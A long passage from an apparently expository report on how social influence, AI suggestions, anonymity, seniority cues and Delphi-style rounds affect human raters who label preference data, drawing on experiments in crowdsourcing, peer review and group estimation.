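A choice between two options is closer in form to a preference label. For *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020) hired about 1,800 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. A third of them answered ten questions freely, for example by estimating the number of dots in a picture. The others saw two randomly generated answers, one above the other, and chose the one they thought was better. Workers who got no further information chose the first answer 52% of the time. Those told that the first answer was the most popular chose it 59% of the time, although the researchers had picked that answer at random.

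Seven percentage points doesn't sound like much, but it is an average over easy and difficult choices. The researchers fitted a model in which a worker answers at random with probability *r*. Otherwise, she takes the first answer regardless of its quality with probability *p*, and failing that she takes whichever answer is closer to her own unstated guess. If *s* is the probability that the first answer is the closer one, then

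P(first answer chosen) = r/2 + (1 − r) × [p + (1 − p) × s]

In the best fits, workers guessed less with the popularity label than without it (*r* fell from 0.28 to 0.08) but favored the first answer more (*p* rose from 0.05 to 0.21).

Now suppose that 60% of workers' own guesses are closer to the better answer, and that the worse answer comes first. Then 45% of workers choose the worse answer if it has no label, but 52% choose it if it is labeled the most popular, so the label reverses the majority. It couldn't do so if more than about 63% of workers' own guesses favored the better answer. Close pairs are therefore the most vulnerable, and they may be common in preference data, since InstructGPT's raters disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons.

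An early lead can also last. Burghardt and colleagues simulated workers who arrived one after another and saw two answers, with the one that had more votes listed first. When the answers were close in quality, the worse one often stayed on top, even after 20,000 votes. A rating tool that shows each rater a running tally could have the same problem with far fewer votes, because the first two or three raters would influence everyone after them.

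The experiment always put the popularity label on the first answer, so it can't separate the effect of believing that an answer is popular from the effect of looking harder at the top of the page. This important weakness also affects a related experiment by Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*. That experiment used real questions and answers from a forum for people learning English. 270 workers saw the answers in random order, and 228 saw them with invented vote counts, sorted from highest to lowest.

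When vote counts were visible, workers chose the upper of two answers 58% of the time and, when shown eight answers, chose one of the top four 68% of the time. Without counts, they slightly preferred the lower of two answers. After the researchers controlled for position, the vote count had no statistically significant relation to workers' choices, but the answer with more votes was also higher on the page, so the two effects are hard to separate. Workers also moved their mouse over the later answers 5% less when counts were visible. A rater who knows which of two answers her colleagues prefer may likewise read the other less carefully and then sincerely report that it is worse.

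*Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals* (Hogg and Lerman, 2015) found that visible vote counts affected recommendations even after accounting for position. Participants recommended science stories from a list of 100, and some of them could see how many earlier participants had recommended each story. After adjustment for content and position, stories in the highest quarter of the range of vote counts received about twice as many recommendations as those in the lowest. Content and position had larger effects, with ratios of three and four. People who opened the full article recommended it 66% of the time if they could see the counts and 50% if they couldn't, so the counts affected people's judgment as well as what they looked at.

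The same experiment offers some evidence in favor of showing votes. Participants who saw the counts spent 20% less time on the task, and their votes matched the stories' underlying appeal about as well as the votes of people who hadn't seen them. That might suit an editor who wants to find good stories quickly. But the counts also made the votes more unequal than the stories' appeal alone would explain, so showing them wouldn't suit someone who wants to know how many people independently like each story.

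Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor reported a much larger experiment in 2013. They added a single fake positive vote to randomly chosen comments on a social news site. The next reader was 32% more likely to vote for such a comment, and its final rating was about 25% higher on average. Fake negative votes had no lasting effect, because later readers corrected them. The medical referees did the reverse, following criticism more readily than praise. So an operation that has shown raters each other's labels can't correct the revised labels with a standard adjustment, because it doesn't know in advance which way they have moved.

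### Suggestions from a language model

A label on the screen may also come from software. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers. The main task was to tag 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. Workers could apply any of 20 tags, such as "not wanting to get the virus", and five people judged each excerpt. A control group worked unaided. Other groups saw tags from OpenAI's GPT-4 as a plain list, as a list labeled as AI-generated, or as choices already highlighted.

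Only 40% of the tags that GPT-4 suggested were applied by a majority of the five unaided workers, compared with 81% to 87% in the groups that saw the suggestions. Telling workers that the tags came from AI evidently did little to discourage their use. The survey's results also changed. Unaided majorities found four excerpts in which someone based vaccine decisions on data, while majorities who had seen the plain list found 19.

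GPT-4 then appeared much better at the task. The researchers used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model applies a wrong tag or misses a correct one. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 when scored against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 when scored against the labels of workers who had seen its list, although its own tags were the same. The score for Meta's model Llama 3.1 likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the workers had seen its suggestions.

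Seeing GPT-4's suggestions didn't save workers time in this experiment. Unaided workers took 54 seconds per excerpt, while those who saw suggestions took 66 to 79, though they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. The workers who saw suggestions were more confident in their work.

Some of the assisted labels may have been better, because people miss things when they have 20 tags to consider, and a list of suggestions can remind them. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent answer key, so they can't say how often this happened. Today's models may also make better suggestions than GPT-4 did. But nobody can check even an excellent model's accuracy against labels it helped write. The same circularity could enter training if a developer shows raters which answer the current reward model scores higher and then trains a new reward model on their choices.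 The new model would partly learn the old one's scoring.

The workers saw the suggestions before answering, so nobody knows which labels they would have given without them or how often they switched. If the tool had recorded a first label, the researchers could have tracked each person's changes and checked whether the suggestions mostly added tags that people had overlooked or replaced judgments they had already made.

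### When other people's answers help

Revising a first judgment can still be sensible. Teplitskiy told Times Higher Education (*Reviewers change their mind after hearing from 'peers'*) that considering other opinions is generally good, and that the concern was that some groups did so more than others.

An earlier draft of the referee study, *Gender, Status, and Openness to Being Wrong*, by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, sets out the standard argument from probability theory. Suppose that a person's own estimate is *x*, with variance τ² (a measure of how uncertain it is), and that *n* other people, whose estimates each have variance σ², average *m*. If everyone's errors are independent, the best revised estimate is

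(x/τ² + n × m/σ²) / (1/τ² + n/σ²)

Suppose a rater gives an answer 7 out of 8, and three equally reliable colleagues each give it 4. If all four judged independently, she should revise her score to (7 + 3 × 4)/4 = 4.75, a bigger change than most of the medical referees made. But if two of the colleagues copied the third, their three labels reflect only one person's judgment, and she should revise only to (7 + 4)/2 = 5.5. A rater who sees three matching labels can't tell these cases apart, but the team collecting the labels can if it locked each one before anyone saw the others.

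If all four raters follow the formula perfectly, they all finish at 4.75, so the manager may gain nothing from having them revise. The manager could get the same number by averaging the first labels, and would still know that somebody had given a 7. Revision helps only if raters know something the average leaves out, such as which of them were guessing. A confidence rating alongside the first label captures some of this. A colleague's reason can also add information, which is why many experts who recommend separate first judgments still want people to exchange reasons afterwards.

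Experiments on estimation have found both drawbacks and benefits in showing people each other's answers. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues had students estimate quantities several times, and let some of them see other people's estimates between attempts. Seeing these brought the students' estimates closer together and made them more confident, but did not reliably improve the group's collective estimate. The later *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports that individuals became more accurate. Participants in groups of six judged proportions, and their median error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 in the first round to 10.0 in the second, after they had seen each other's estimates, and to 9.8 in the third.

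These results are compatible. Someone whose estimate is far from the group's average usually gets closer to the truth by moving toward that average, even if the average doesn't change. So letting raters see other people's answers may help an operation that will rely on one person's final label. It helps much less if the operation already has several people's labels and can combine them.

When everyone errs in the same direction, the average is wrong too. People tend to underestimate large quantities, and Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Crowd control*, note that sharing randomly chosen estimates does not reduce this bias. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how estimates bunch around the biased answer after people see one another's, so the group seems to agree on an answer that may be far from the truth. Raters who all like long, confident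 answers would presumably reassure each other in the same way if they saw each other's labels.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with a total of 2,885 participants. They concluded that whether influence helps depends on how its concentration in a few people interacts with the distribution of first estimates. A manager can see who influences whom, for example when one team lead's verdict reaches everyone in a chat room, but can know the distribution of first estimates only if someone has recorded them. Even a manager who plans to share labels therefore has reason to collect them separately first.

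All of these participants were estimating numbers, so they could move their estimates slightly toward other people's. A rater who only chooses between two answers has to keep her label or reverse it, so she can't express a slight change of mind. A scale for strength of preference, like the one for HelpSteer3-Preference, would at least let her move from "much better" to "slightly better".

Perhaps the most favorable recent result for visible labels comes from a task closer to content moderation. For *Collab*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 90 people to find manipulated videos over seven days. One group saw a combined version of other members' marks, and another saw nobody else's. The first group's F1 score was 0.88 and the second's was about 0.80. However, people in the first group labeled an average of 191 of the 240 videos, while those in the second labeled only 62. The scoring treated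 every unlabeled video as real, so people who labeled fewer videos would have missed more fakes however good their judgment was.

Seeing other people's marks may have kept participants interested, which would be an advantage with volunteers but matters less for paid raters with a fixed set of items. Zhang and colleagues recommend that people make their first annotations independently, but by default their tool showed the regions that others had marked and hid only the details until someone asked for them. A person who saw a colored box around a face therefore already knew where a colleague had found something suspicious.

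### What a locked label costs

One objection to locking is that people may cling to an answer they have committed to, even after seeing good evidence against it. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* by having 108 computer science researchers referee a fake paper. One group first saw a frozen version of an animated graph, which made the paper's method look weak. After this group submitted their scores, the experimenters blamed a technical error, showed them the full animation and let them revise. A control group saw the full animation from the start.

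The trial found no sign that the first group clung to their original scores. Clinging would have kept their revised scores below the control group's, but a randomly chosen control score was no more likely to be higher than a revised score than to be lower. The trial could have missed a small effect, and the broken graph gave participants an unusually easy reason to change their minds. A rater who learns that three colleagues disagree with her has no such reason, and may defend her first label out of pride. The tool's wording could help a little, for instance by asking what she thinks now that she has seen the reference table instead of asking her to correct a mistake.

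Storing a first label takes almost no extra work. The extra work comes from having several people judge each item and then look at it again. An operation that can't have every item reviewed twice could lock all first labels and reveal other people's labels only for a random sample of items. For some of that sample, the tool should instead show raters only their own label again, as Teplitskiy and colleagues did. If raters switch 12% of the time after seeing colleagues' labels and 3% of the time after seeing only their own, about nine percentage points of the switching are due to the colleagues. Without the comparison, a manager would attribute to colleagues' influence some changes that raters would have made anyway on a second reading.

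Locking a rater's first label protects it only from influence that arrives after she has answered. If she knows the team lead will read that label with her name on it, she can try to guess what the lead would choose and defer to that guess without having seen anyone's label.

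## Hiding names and seniority, and what that costs

A rater who is unwilling to contradict her team lead has less to worry about if the lead can't tell which label is hers. Her colleagues may also take her opinion more seriously if they don't know that she joined last month. But names also let people recognize an expert, give credit for careful work and ask a colleague what she meant, and an operation that hides names loses some of these benefits.

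### Whose name, and from whom

Under peer anonymity, the mildest arrangement, raters can't tell which colleague gave which label, though managers may know. The company can still pay people, clear up misunderstandings and remove anyone who cheats. Peer anonymity also makes it harder for two raters to pass an agreement check by arranging matching answers in a private chat, provided the tool doesn't reveal who else has the same item. It does little for raters who worry mainly about their manager.

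A company can also hide raters' names from the quality reviewer, so that she can't approve a friend's work without checking it or judge a newcomer's more harshly. But she may then not notice when one person keeps making the same mistake, unless the tool groups that person's labels under a code. Hiding the reviewer's name from the rater might make corrections easier to accept. Xiao and Xiao, in *Effects of Anonymity on Comment Persuasiveness in Wikipedia Articles for Deletion Discussions*, mention research in which people reacted more positively to anonymous feedback than to feedback from a peer or an authority. But in the Indian annotation firms, rejected work came back as rework that didn't count toward the daily target, so raters had good reason to learn what reviewers accepted, even if they never learned who the reviewers were.

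Names are hardest to hide from managers, since somebody has to pay the raters. One solution is to give each rater a random code and let only the supplier's payroll staff keep the list matching codes to names. Deleting identities altogether would be a mistake, because an auditor could no longer measure a rater's reliability or test for copying.

Pseudonyms and badges reveal something about a rater without naming her. If a colleague always appears as "Rater 4", the others can learn from experience that Rater 4 is good at spotting coding errors, but they may also start deferring to Rater 4 about everything else. A badge such as "pharmacist", or a score such as "92% correct on dosing questions", shows expertise directly. Badges and scores are both seniority cues, meaning anything that reveals rank or expertise, and raters may follow them even where the expertise doesn't apply.

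### Why a badge can change a choice

Sociologists have studied the effect of such cues since the 1960s. According to status characteristics theory, which Joseph Berger and his colleagues developed, people working on a shared task use visible differences in status to form expectations about how well each of them will do it. Some differences are relevant to the task, such as a pharmacist's training when the group has to judge a dose. Others, such as age, gender or job title, may be irrelevant, but people tend to act as if they matter unless something shows that they don't. Group members then give those they expect to do well more chances to speak, value their contributions more, and defer to them in disagreements.

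The standard experiment for testing this theory is unusually close to preference labeling. Two participants who can't see each other choose between two options, for example whether a pattern contains more black or more white. Each then sees what the other supposedly chose and makes a final choice. The researchers invent most of the disagreements and use patterns with no obvious answer. They measure how often participants keep their first choice when the partner seems to disagree, which is one minus the switch rate.

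In a 1968 experiment of this kind, James Moore told some women at a junior college that their partner attended Stanford University, and told others that she was in high school. Those who believed their partner was at Stanford kept their first choice less often. They never met her, she couldn't punish them for disagreeing, and attending Stanford is little evidence of how well someone judges black and white. A "senior rater" badge could plausibly have the same effect on a choice between two jokes, even where nobody fears the senior raters.

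Status may matter less in typed communication. In 1991 Vitaly Dubrovsky, Sara Kiesler and Beheruz Sethna reported an experiment with groups of one high-status member and three low-status members. The high-status member dominated face-to-face discussions, but much less so when the same groups used email. Since raters mostly work through software, rank may influence them less than it would in person.

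### A conference that hid half its referees' names

The best evidence on hiding names from peers comes from an experiment at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), which Rastogi, Song and colleagues describe in *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other* (2024). They randomly assigned papers and referees to two arms, and gave referees only papers from their own arm. Referees of the same paper could see one another's names in one arm but not in the other. After withdrawals, the arm with names had 310 papers and the arm without had 322, and each arm had 289 referees.

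Each paper usually had three or four referees. They first wrote separate reviews with scores, then read each other's reviews and discussed the paper on a typed forum, where they could revise their scores. A meta-reviewer, whose job is much like that of an associate editor at a journal, then accepted or rejected the paper. Authors and referees were anonymous to each other in both arms.

To measure the influence of rank, the researchers counted professors and other professional researchers as senior, and graduate students and postdoctoral researchers as junior. They looked only at papers that had referees of both kinds, 242 in each arm. The referee closest to the decision was the one with the highest initial score if the meta-reviewer accepted the paper, or the lowest if the meta-reviewer rejected it.

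| | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Decision closest to senior referees only | 122 of 242 papers (50%) | 96 of 242 papers (40%) |
| Decision closest to junior referees only | 60 (25%) | 70 (29%) |
| Senior and junior referees equally close | 60 (25%) | 76 (31%) |
| Forum posts per junior referee and paper, all papers | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Forum posts per senior referee and paper, all papers | 0.40 | 0.49 |

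Rastogi and colleagues scored each paper 1 if only senior referees were closest, −1 if only junior referees were, and 0 for a tie. The average was 0.26 with visible names and 0.11 with hidden ones, a gap of 0.15. If names made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.04), which is fairly weak evidence for a single trial. A rough 95% interval for the gap runs from barely above zero to about 0.3, so the true effect could be negligible or twice the estimate.

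Senior referees wrote more than half of the reviews in both arms, so the average should be positive even if rank had no influence. Their share was slightly higher in the arm with visible names, 63% compared with 60%, which would by itself bring a few more decisions close to a senior score. This imbalance probably explains little of the gap, about 0.02 or 0.03 if the organizers assigned referees to papers without regard to rank.

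The researchers call the additional influence of senior referees "undue", but they had no independent measure of which papers deserved acceptance. If professors judge papers better than students do, hiding names may have made some decisions worse. The trial supports only the conclusion that visible names moved decisions toward the views of higher-ranked referees.

### What the meta-reviewers could see

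The same pool of meta-reviewers served both arms and saw the referees' names in each. Suppose some of them trusted professors more than students, and this tipped ten extra decisions toward senior referees in each arm. The gap between 122 papers and 96 would still be 26, because both numbers would include those ten. The gap therefore measures only the effect of referees seeing one another's names. They may revise their scores to match a professor's, argue less firmly against one, or write differently because a professor is reading. Counting whose initial scores were closest to the decision doesn't show which of these happened.

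The meta-reviewer's counterpart in a rating operation is the lead or quality reviewer who settles disagreements. If she favors experienced raters whenever she sees their names, hiding raters' names from each other won't stop her. Hiding the names from her too might have a larger effect than the one at UAI, or might add nothing. The trial offers no evidence either way.

It is unclear how far even the peer effect carries over from referees to raters. A student who contradicts a professor may later need that professor's goodwill, much as a rater may need her lead's. But referees spend far longer on a paper than raters spend on two chatbot answers, and they have already defended their opinion in a written review. A rater who spent four minutes on an item may give up her opinion more easily. On the other hand, many raters never discuss an item with anyone, so names would influence them less often.

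### Junior referees kept talking

In the UAI trial, junior referees posted almost exactly as often with visible names as with hidden ones, and in both arms they posted more often than the seniors. This does not support the common argument for anonymity, that junior people keep quiet when senior people know who they are. Hiding names seems to have encouraged the seniors instead. Overall, referees wrote 0.53 posts per paper when names were hidden and 0.46 when they were visible (p = 0.051), but the share who posted at all was nearly the same, at 36% and 34%.

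Counting posts doesn't distinguish a student who writes "I agree with the other reviewer" from one who defends an unpopular score. The trial also began with separate reviews, so juniors had recorded their opinions before they saw who their colleagues were. New raters may well say less in an operation that asks for opinions in an open chat without first recording each rater's label.

Only 132 referees, about 23%, answered the survey about their experience. Those with hidden names reported feeling slightly less comfortable expressing their opinions (an average of 3.85 out of 5) than those with visible names (4.10), though a difference this size could easily be chance. Referees and meta-reviewers still rated feeling safe to express an opinion as the most important consideration in choosing a policy. On average, they slightly favored hiding names (0.35 on a scale from −2 to 2).

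Conference organizers have worried that anonymous referees would be rude to each other. Rastogi and colleagues had a language model score every post for politeness from 1 to 5, and averaged sixty scores for each post. Posts scored 3.73 without names and 3.71 with them. However, the meta-reviewers could see who had written each post, so nobody could be rude without a person in authority knowing. Peer anonymity in a rating operation would usually keep this check, but full anonymity would remove it.

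Twelve of 167 respondents said they had experienced dishonest behavior connected with visible names, eleven of them at other conferences. Some described authors learning who their referees were and then pressuring them. Two recalled famous researchers using their standing to give their own reviews more weight.

### How names leak

Colleagues may still be able to guess who wrote a label after the name is removed. Some of the UAI respondents described a meta-reviewer who mentioned a referee's name in a supposedly anonymous discussion, and well-known researchers who revealed their identities to sway such discussions. Respondents also pointed out that someone who sees colleagues' names on some reviews can learn their writing styles and recognize them in others. A company has the same problem if it trains raters on examples with signed explanations and then hides names during live work.

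A bare choice between A and B reveals almost nothing about its author, but a written reason can reveal a lot, especially in a small team. Suppose that a rater reads anonymous notes from the other five members of her team, each of whom is equally likely to have written them. One colleague begins 60% of her notes with "Overall", while the other four do so 10% of the time. The probability that a note beginning with "Overall" is hers is

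0.6 / (0.6 + 4 × 0.1) = 60%

If two such notes appear under the same pseudonym, and people's habits are independent from one note to the next, the probability that she wrote them rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 4 × 0.01), or 90%. In a pool of 199 possible writers with the same habits, it would be only about 15%. So a stable pseudonym protects people much better in a large pool than in a small team, and the protection weakens as notes accumulate.

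Other details can give people away. A remark about what the client said yesterday probably comes from a lead, a note written at three in the morning comes from someone on the night shift, and a "pharmacist" badge identifies its holder if the team has only one pharmacist.

An operation can reduce these leaks by drawing the raters for each item from a large pool and changing pseudonyms between items. It can replace free text with a list of reasons, such as "factual error" or "ignores the question", though raters can't point out a problem that isn't on the list. Software could also rewrite each note in a neutral style, which would hide the phrasing but might remove the detail that made the note useful, or turn a tentative doubt into a firm objection. Someone should compare a sample of the rewritten notes with the originals.

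### When anonymous people conform more

Research on online groups has often found that people conform more when their identities are hidden, which suggests that fear of disapproval is not the only reason they conform. *The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts* (Huang and Li, 2016) combined 23 results from 13 articles, with a total of 2,042 participants. On average, anonymous participants conformed slightly more to their group's norms (correlation 0.16, 95% interval 0.08 to 0.24).

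The usual explanation is the social identity model of deindividuation effects, or SIDE. In this model, people think of themselves partly as individuals and partly as members of groups. When faces and personal details are missing, people notice fewer differences between the members of their group. If they already have a reason to think of themselves as a group, the group becomes more important to them. They adopt its norms willingly, not to avoid punishment, so hiding their names doesn't release them from any pressure.

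Postmes, Spears and colleagues, in *Social Influence in Computer-Mediated Communication* (2001), tried to produce this effect in the laboratory. They divided 75 students into 21 groups and had them unscramble sentences, about efficiency in some groups and about caring for people in others. The sentences were meant to put the students in that frame of mind without their noticing. Each group then discussed by computer how an overcrowded hospital should cope. Half the groups saw photographs of their members, and the others saw only user codes.

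Afterwards each student privately proposed a solution, and two coders rated on a five-point scale how strongly it stressed efficiency. Without photographs, groups that had read about efficiency averaged 3.70 and those that had read about caring averaged 2.51. With photographs, the averages were 2.98 and 3.75 respectively, so the sentences had, if anything, the opposite of their intended effect.

In a second experiment with 16 groups, only two of each group's four members read sentences about efficiency. In groups without photographs, the other two used more words about efficiency as the discussion went on, which suggests they picked up the norm from their colleagues. Members of these groups also identified more strongly with their group, and this stronger identification statistically accounted for much of the effect on their solutions.

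These experiments warrant caution because they used few groups, and because later researchers have failed to reproduce several well-known results that relied on scrambled sentences. Everyone also had a stable user code, whether or not photographs were visible. The experiments therefore compared pseudonyms with and without faces, which is quite different from hiding a team lead's name and job title.

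Huang and Li's breakdown of the results supports the same conclusion. Hiding pictures had a correlation of 0.33 with conformity. The correlations for putting people in separate rooms (0.05) and withholding personal details, such as hobbies and favorite movies (0.04), did not differ reliably from zero. The individual results ranged from −0.41 to 0.76, and chance variation between samples could explain only about a quarter of that spread. Since the analysis covered only published journal articles, it may have missed unpublished experiments that found no effect.

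Reviewers disagree about the direction of at least one result. Huang and Li list Michail Tsikerdekis's 2013 study of Wikipedia as finding slightly more conformity under anonymity, with a correlation of 0.10, while Xiao and Xiao describe it as finding slightly less. Reversing this result would lower the overall average only to about 0.15, but the disagreement gives some idea of how hard it is to compare studies that define anonymity and conformity differently.

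### Seeing others and being seen

In most of these experiments, participants who saw photographs of their colleagues also knew that their colleagues could see theirs. Sassenberg, in *The two faces of anonymity*, separated seeing others from being seen. Some participants saw pictures of the other members and some did not, and they were told either that the others could see their picture or that they could not.

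In the first of two such experiments, students at the University of Göttingen discussed political questions in groups of three. Neither seeing the others nor being seen by them had a consistent effect by itself, but students moved further toward their group's norm when everyone was visible or nobody was than when they could only see or only be seen. A second experiment, without live discussion, found the same pattern in how much participants agreed with their supposed colleagues, and weaker signs of it in two other measures.

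Sassenberg had not predicted this, and it would be rash to redesign a rating tool around it. It is still relevant, because one-way visibility is normal in rating operations. A quality reviewer often sees a rater's name while the rater sees only the decision. At UAI, too, the meta-reviewers knew who the referees were, but not vice versa. Experiments in which either all peers can see each other or none can may be a poor guide to such arrangements.

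Another of Sassenberg's experiments shows how much these findings can depend on the analysis. Men and women read statements about nuclear power from members of both sexes, with or without photographs. Across all participants, the photographs didn't affect how much they agreed with the statements. The predicted effect appeared only after he excluded the third of participants whose own opinions didn't match the supposed norm for their sex.

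SIDE predicts that anonymity increases conformity when people already think of themselves as a group, and this condition may be the most useful part of the theory for a manager. In Huang and Li's analysis, anonymity correlated with conformity at 0.22 when participants knew of a rival group and at 0.10 when they didn't, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. A company that hides raters' names but gives each team a mascot and a weekly ranking against other teams could encourage the conformity it hoped to prevent. If a team believes that good raters prefer thorough answers, its members may favor the longer answer without ever seeing one another's labels. This is a problem if the company wants each rater's own view rather than a shared policy.

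### Anonymous reasons may persuade less

When raters exchange reasons, a good argument should change minds whoever makes it. Anonymity removes the advantage of rank, but people may also discount an argument because they don't know where it came from. Xiao and Xiao describe experiments by Russell Haines and colleagues (2006) in which people were more willing to give unpopular opinions anonymously, but their anonymous comments persuaded others less. Haines and colleagues suspected that readers mistook several people's anonymous comments for one person repeating the same argument.

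If that is right, pseudonyms would solve part of the problem, because "Rater 2" and "Rater 5" are clearly two people. But they wouldn't help readers judge whether either rater knows anything about the subject.

Xiao and Xiao studied debates on Wikipedia about whether to delete an article. They counted a comment as persuasive if it argued for the eventual outcome, and they left out debates in which most comments were on the winning side, so that a majority couldn't outvote the rest. They compared 3,069 users who had disclosed their gender on the site with 7,677 who had not. Those who had disclosed it were more persuasive, and they also tended to reveal more about themselves in general.

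This doesn't show that giving a name makes an argument stronger. Xiao and Xiao suggest that the more identifiable users may have been more motivated, or may have learned over time how to persuade people and earned a good reputation. A comment can also match the outcome without having influenced it. Wikipedia users choose how much to reveal, whereas a rating tool would decide for everyone.

Anonymity makes a rater less persuasive. That is probably good when she gives only a label, but it is a problem when she notices, for example, that an answer has confused milligrams with micrograms. Her colleagues should believe her then, and they are less likely to believe an anonymous note unless it points to something they can check.

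### Visible co-workers and effort

Anonymous people may also put in less effort. In *Motivating crowds using social facilitation and social transparency*, Huang and Fu (2013) had online workers label images. Workers who could compare their labels with another worker's produced more labels, and those who also exchanged demographic information with that worker produced even more.

More labels can describe an image more fully. A preference rater usually gives one label per item, so she would have to work faster to raise her output, and she might do that by reading less. The experiment therefore suggests that visible colleagues motivate people, but not that they would make raters judge answers more carefully. Huang and Fu's workers also saw each other's labels, which a rating tool should allow only after the first label.

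The UAI trial offers a little evidence about effort in more demanding work. When asked whether other referees had taken the job seriously and put in effort, referees with hidden names gave an average rating of 3.37 out of 5, and those with visible names gave 3.17. The difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't suggest that hiding names reduced effort. A few respondents, though, thought that referees write better reviews when colleagues can see who deserves the credit.

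Showing raters how their colleagues work can mislead them even when names are hidden. *The Perverse Effects of Social Transparency on Online Advice Taking* (2015) reports three experiments on whether people take mediocre advice more readily when they can see how the adviser produced it. Participants were more likely to follow a financial adviser when they could see a history of the web pages the adviser had visited. A rating tool that shows that a colleague spent eleven minutes on an item and opened four references might make her label look better than it is. Time and effort are some evidence of quality, but a rater who reads four references can still misunderstand them.

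A company could instead tell raters what their work is for. *Workflow Transparency in a Microtask Marketplace* (2012) studied how this information affects online workers' motivation, and the results were weaker in an experiment with less experienced workers. The company could also show raters their own results on test items, or colleagues' work on closed items. None of this requires showing who gave which label on an item that others still have to judge.

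### Matching the arrangement to the purpose

The evidence doesn't favor one arrangement for every kind of label. The recommendations below combine the results above with the purposes Coyne distinguishes, and nobody has tested them on preference raters.

| Purpose | What raters see about each other | What the person settling a disagreement sees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a company policy | No names; official rulings carry the policy team's name | Labels and reasons without names | Harder to coach individuals |
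| Check a fact | No names; relevant qualification or test results, shown after the first label | Labels, reasons and the same expertise information | A badge may identify someone or influence unrelated questions |
| Survey a community's views | Nothing | Nothing, because nobody should overrule the labels | Raters can't learn from each other |
| Train new raters | Names, after the first label | Names | New raters may learn to please particular people |

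In policy work, raters should be able to see that a ruling comes from someone with the authority to make it, or they can't distinguish it from a colleague's opinion. They don't need to know whether that person has a reputation for good taste. For a factual check, the tool should show a pharmacist's badge beside a question about a drug's dose, but not when raters judge the tone of the answer. A survey may need to record raters' age, region or first language so that analysts can see which groups disagree, but the raters don't need to see this information.

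When raters exchange reasons, each person's pseudonym should stay the same within an item and change for the next one. Readers can then tell that three objections come from three people, but can't easily connect one rater's notes over several weeks. The tool should keep a hidden permanent code for each rater for pay and later analysis.

Some UAI respondents suggested revealing names after a discussion, which would let people thank each other, follow up on a good argument and learn from experienced colleagues. However, raters who expect their lead to see their names later may let that influence their choices. It is safer to reveal names only on a few training items and to tell raters in advance which ones.

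Hiding names achieves little in a team of four who sit together and know each other's opinions. If the four include the only pharmacist and the team lead, almost any useful information about expertise will identify someone. Such a team would do better to send its disputed items to raters in another office, who have never met the lead and don't depend on her for work.

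## Running a second anonymous round by the Delphi method

Raters who disagree about two answers may each have noticed something the others missed. If they met to discuss it, the team lead would probably be in the room. The Delphi method lets people reconsider a judgment without meeting. They answer a question separately, a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the responses, and they answer again.

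### Replacing the meeting

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wanted the most reliable consensus they could get from seven experts. The experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output by a given amount, so nobody could check the result.

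*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes three flaws in meetings. The person who talks most has a lot of influence, although talking a lot has very little to do with knowing a lot. Much of the conversation serves the interests of individuals or the group and does nothing to solve the problem. People also feel pressure to conform, as Asch's experiments had shown.

Delphi's four features address these problems. Anonymous questionnaires make it harder for anyone to win an argument through rank or persistence. Repeated rounds let people change their minds without losing face. Controlled feedback lets the coordinator decide what participants see between rounds, usually the median (the middle answer) and the quartiles (which mark off the middle half of the answers). The group's answer is a statistical summary of the last round, such as its median, so people's opinions count even if they still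 disagree.

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes an early version in which the coordinator invited people whose answers fell outside the middle half to defend or reconsider them. This brings out unusual reasons, but it also makes extra work for dissenters, while people near the median don't have to explain their answers. A tired rater could avoid that work by moving toward the middle.

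Khodyakov (2023) reports in *Generating evidence using the Delphi method* that his team found about 20,000 articles that used or discussed the method, nearly two-thirds of them in medical journals. Far fewer experiments have tested whether it works.

### Delphi against face-to-face groups

Dalkey and his colleagues ran a series of experiments in 1968, mostly with university students. They took questions from almanacs, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Participants didn't know the answers but could make reasonable guesses, which the researchers could check.

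In one experiment, ten graduate students formed two groups of five, and each group answered half of 20 questions by discussion and half by questionnaire. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer to 13 questions and the discussions to seven. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

In another experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions, saw the median and quartiles of the group's answers, and answered again. The median became more accurate on eight questions and less accurate on four. The participants then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered a third time, which improved nine medians and worsened eight. But discussion always came last, when there may have been less room to improve.

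Dalkey also cites a dissertation by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi groups did better on 13, and groups free to use any method did better on two. When Campbell then had the groups discuss some of the indices face to face, the Delphi groups' forecasts got worse in seven of nine cases, while the other groups' forecasts improved in six of nine. The Delphi forecasts may have had more room to get worse, since they were better to begin with.

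Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, reviewed the later research. Delphi was more accurate than ordinary group discussion in five studies, less accurate in one, and not clearly different in two. In another study, the result depended on the task. They caution that most of these groups were much simpler than real ones. Experts who care about the outcome and know each other's strengths might do better in a meeting than students guessing at almanac facts. Raters are between the two, because they have practice at the task but may not know which colleague is good at what.

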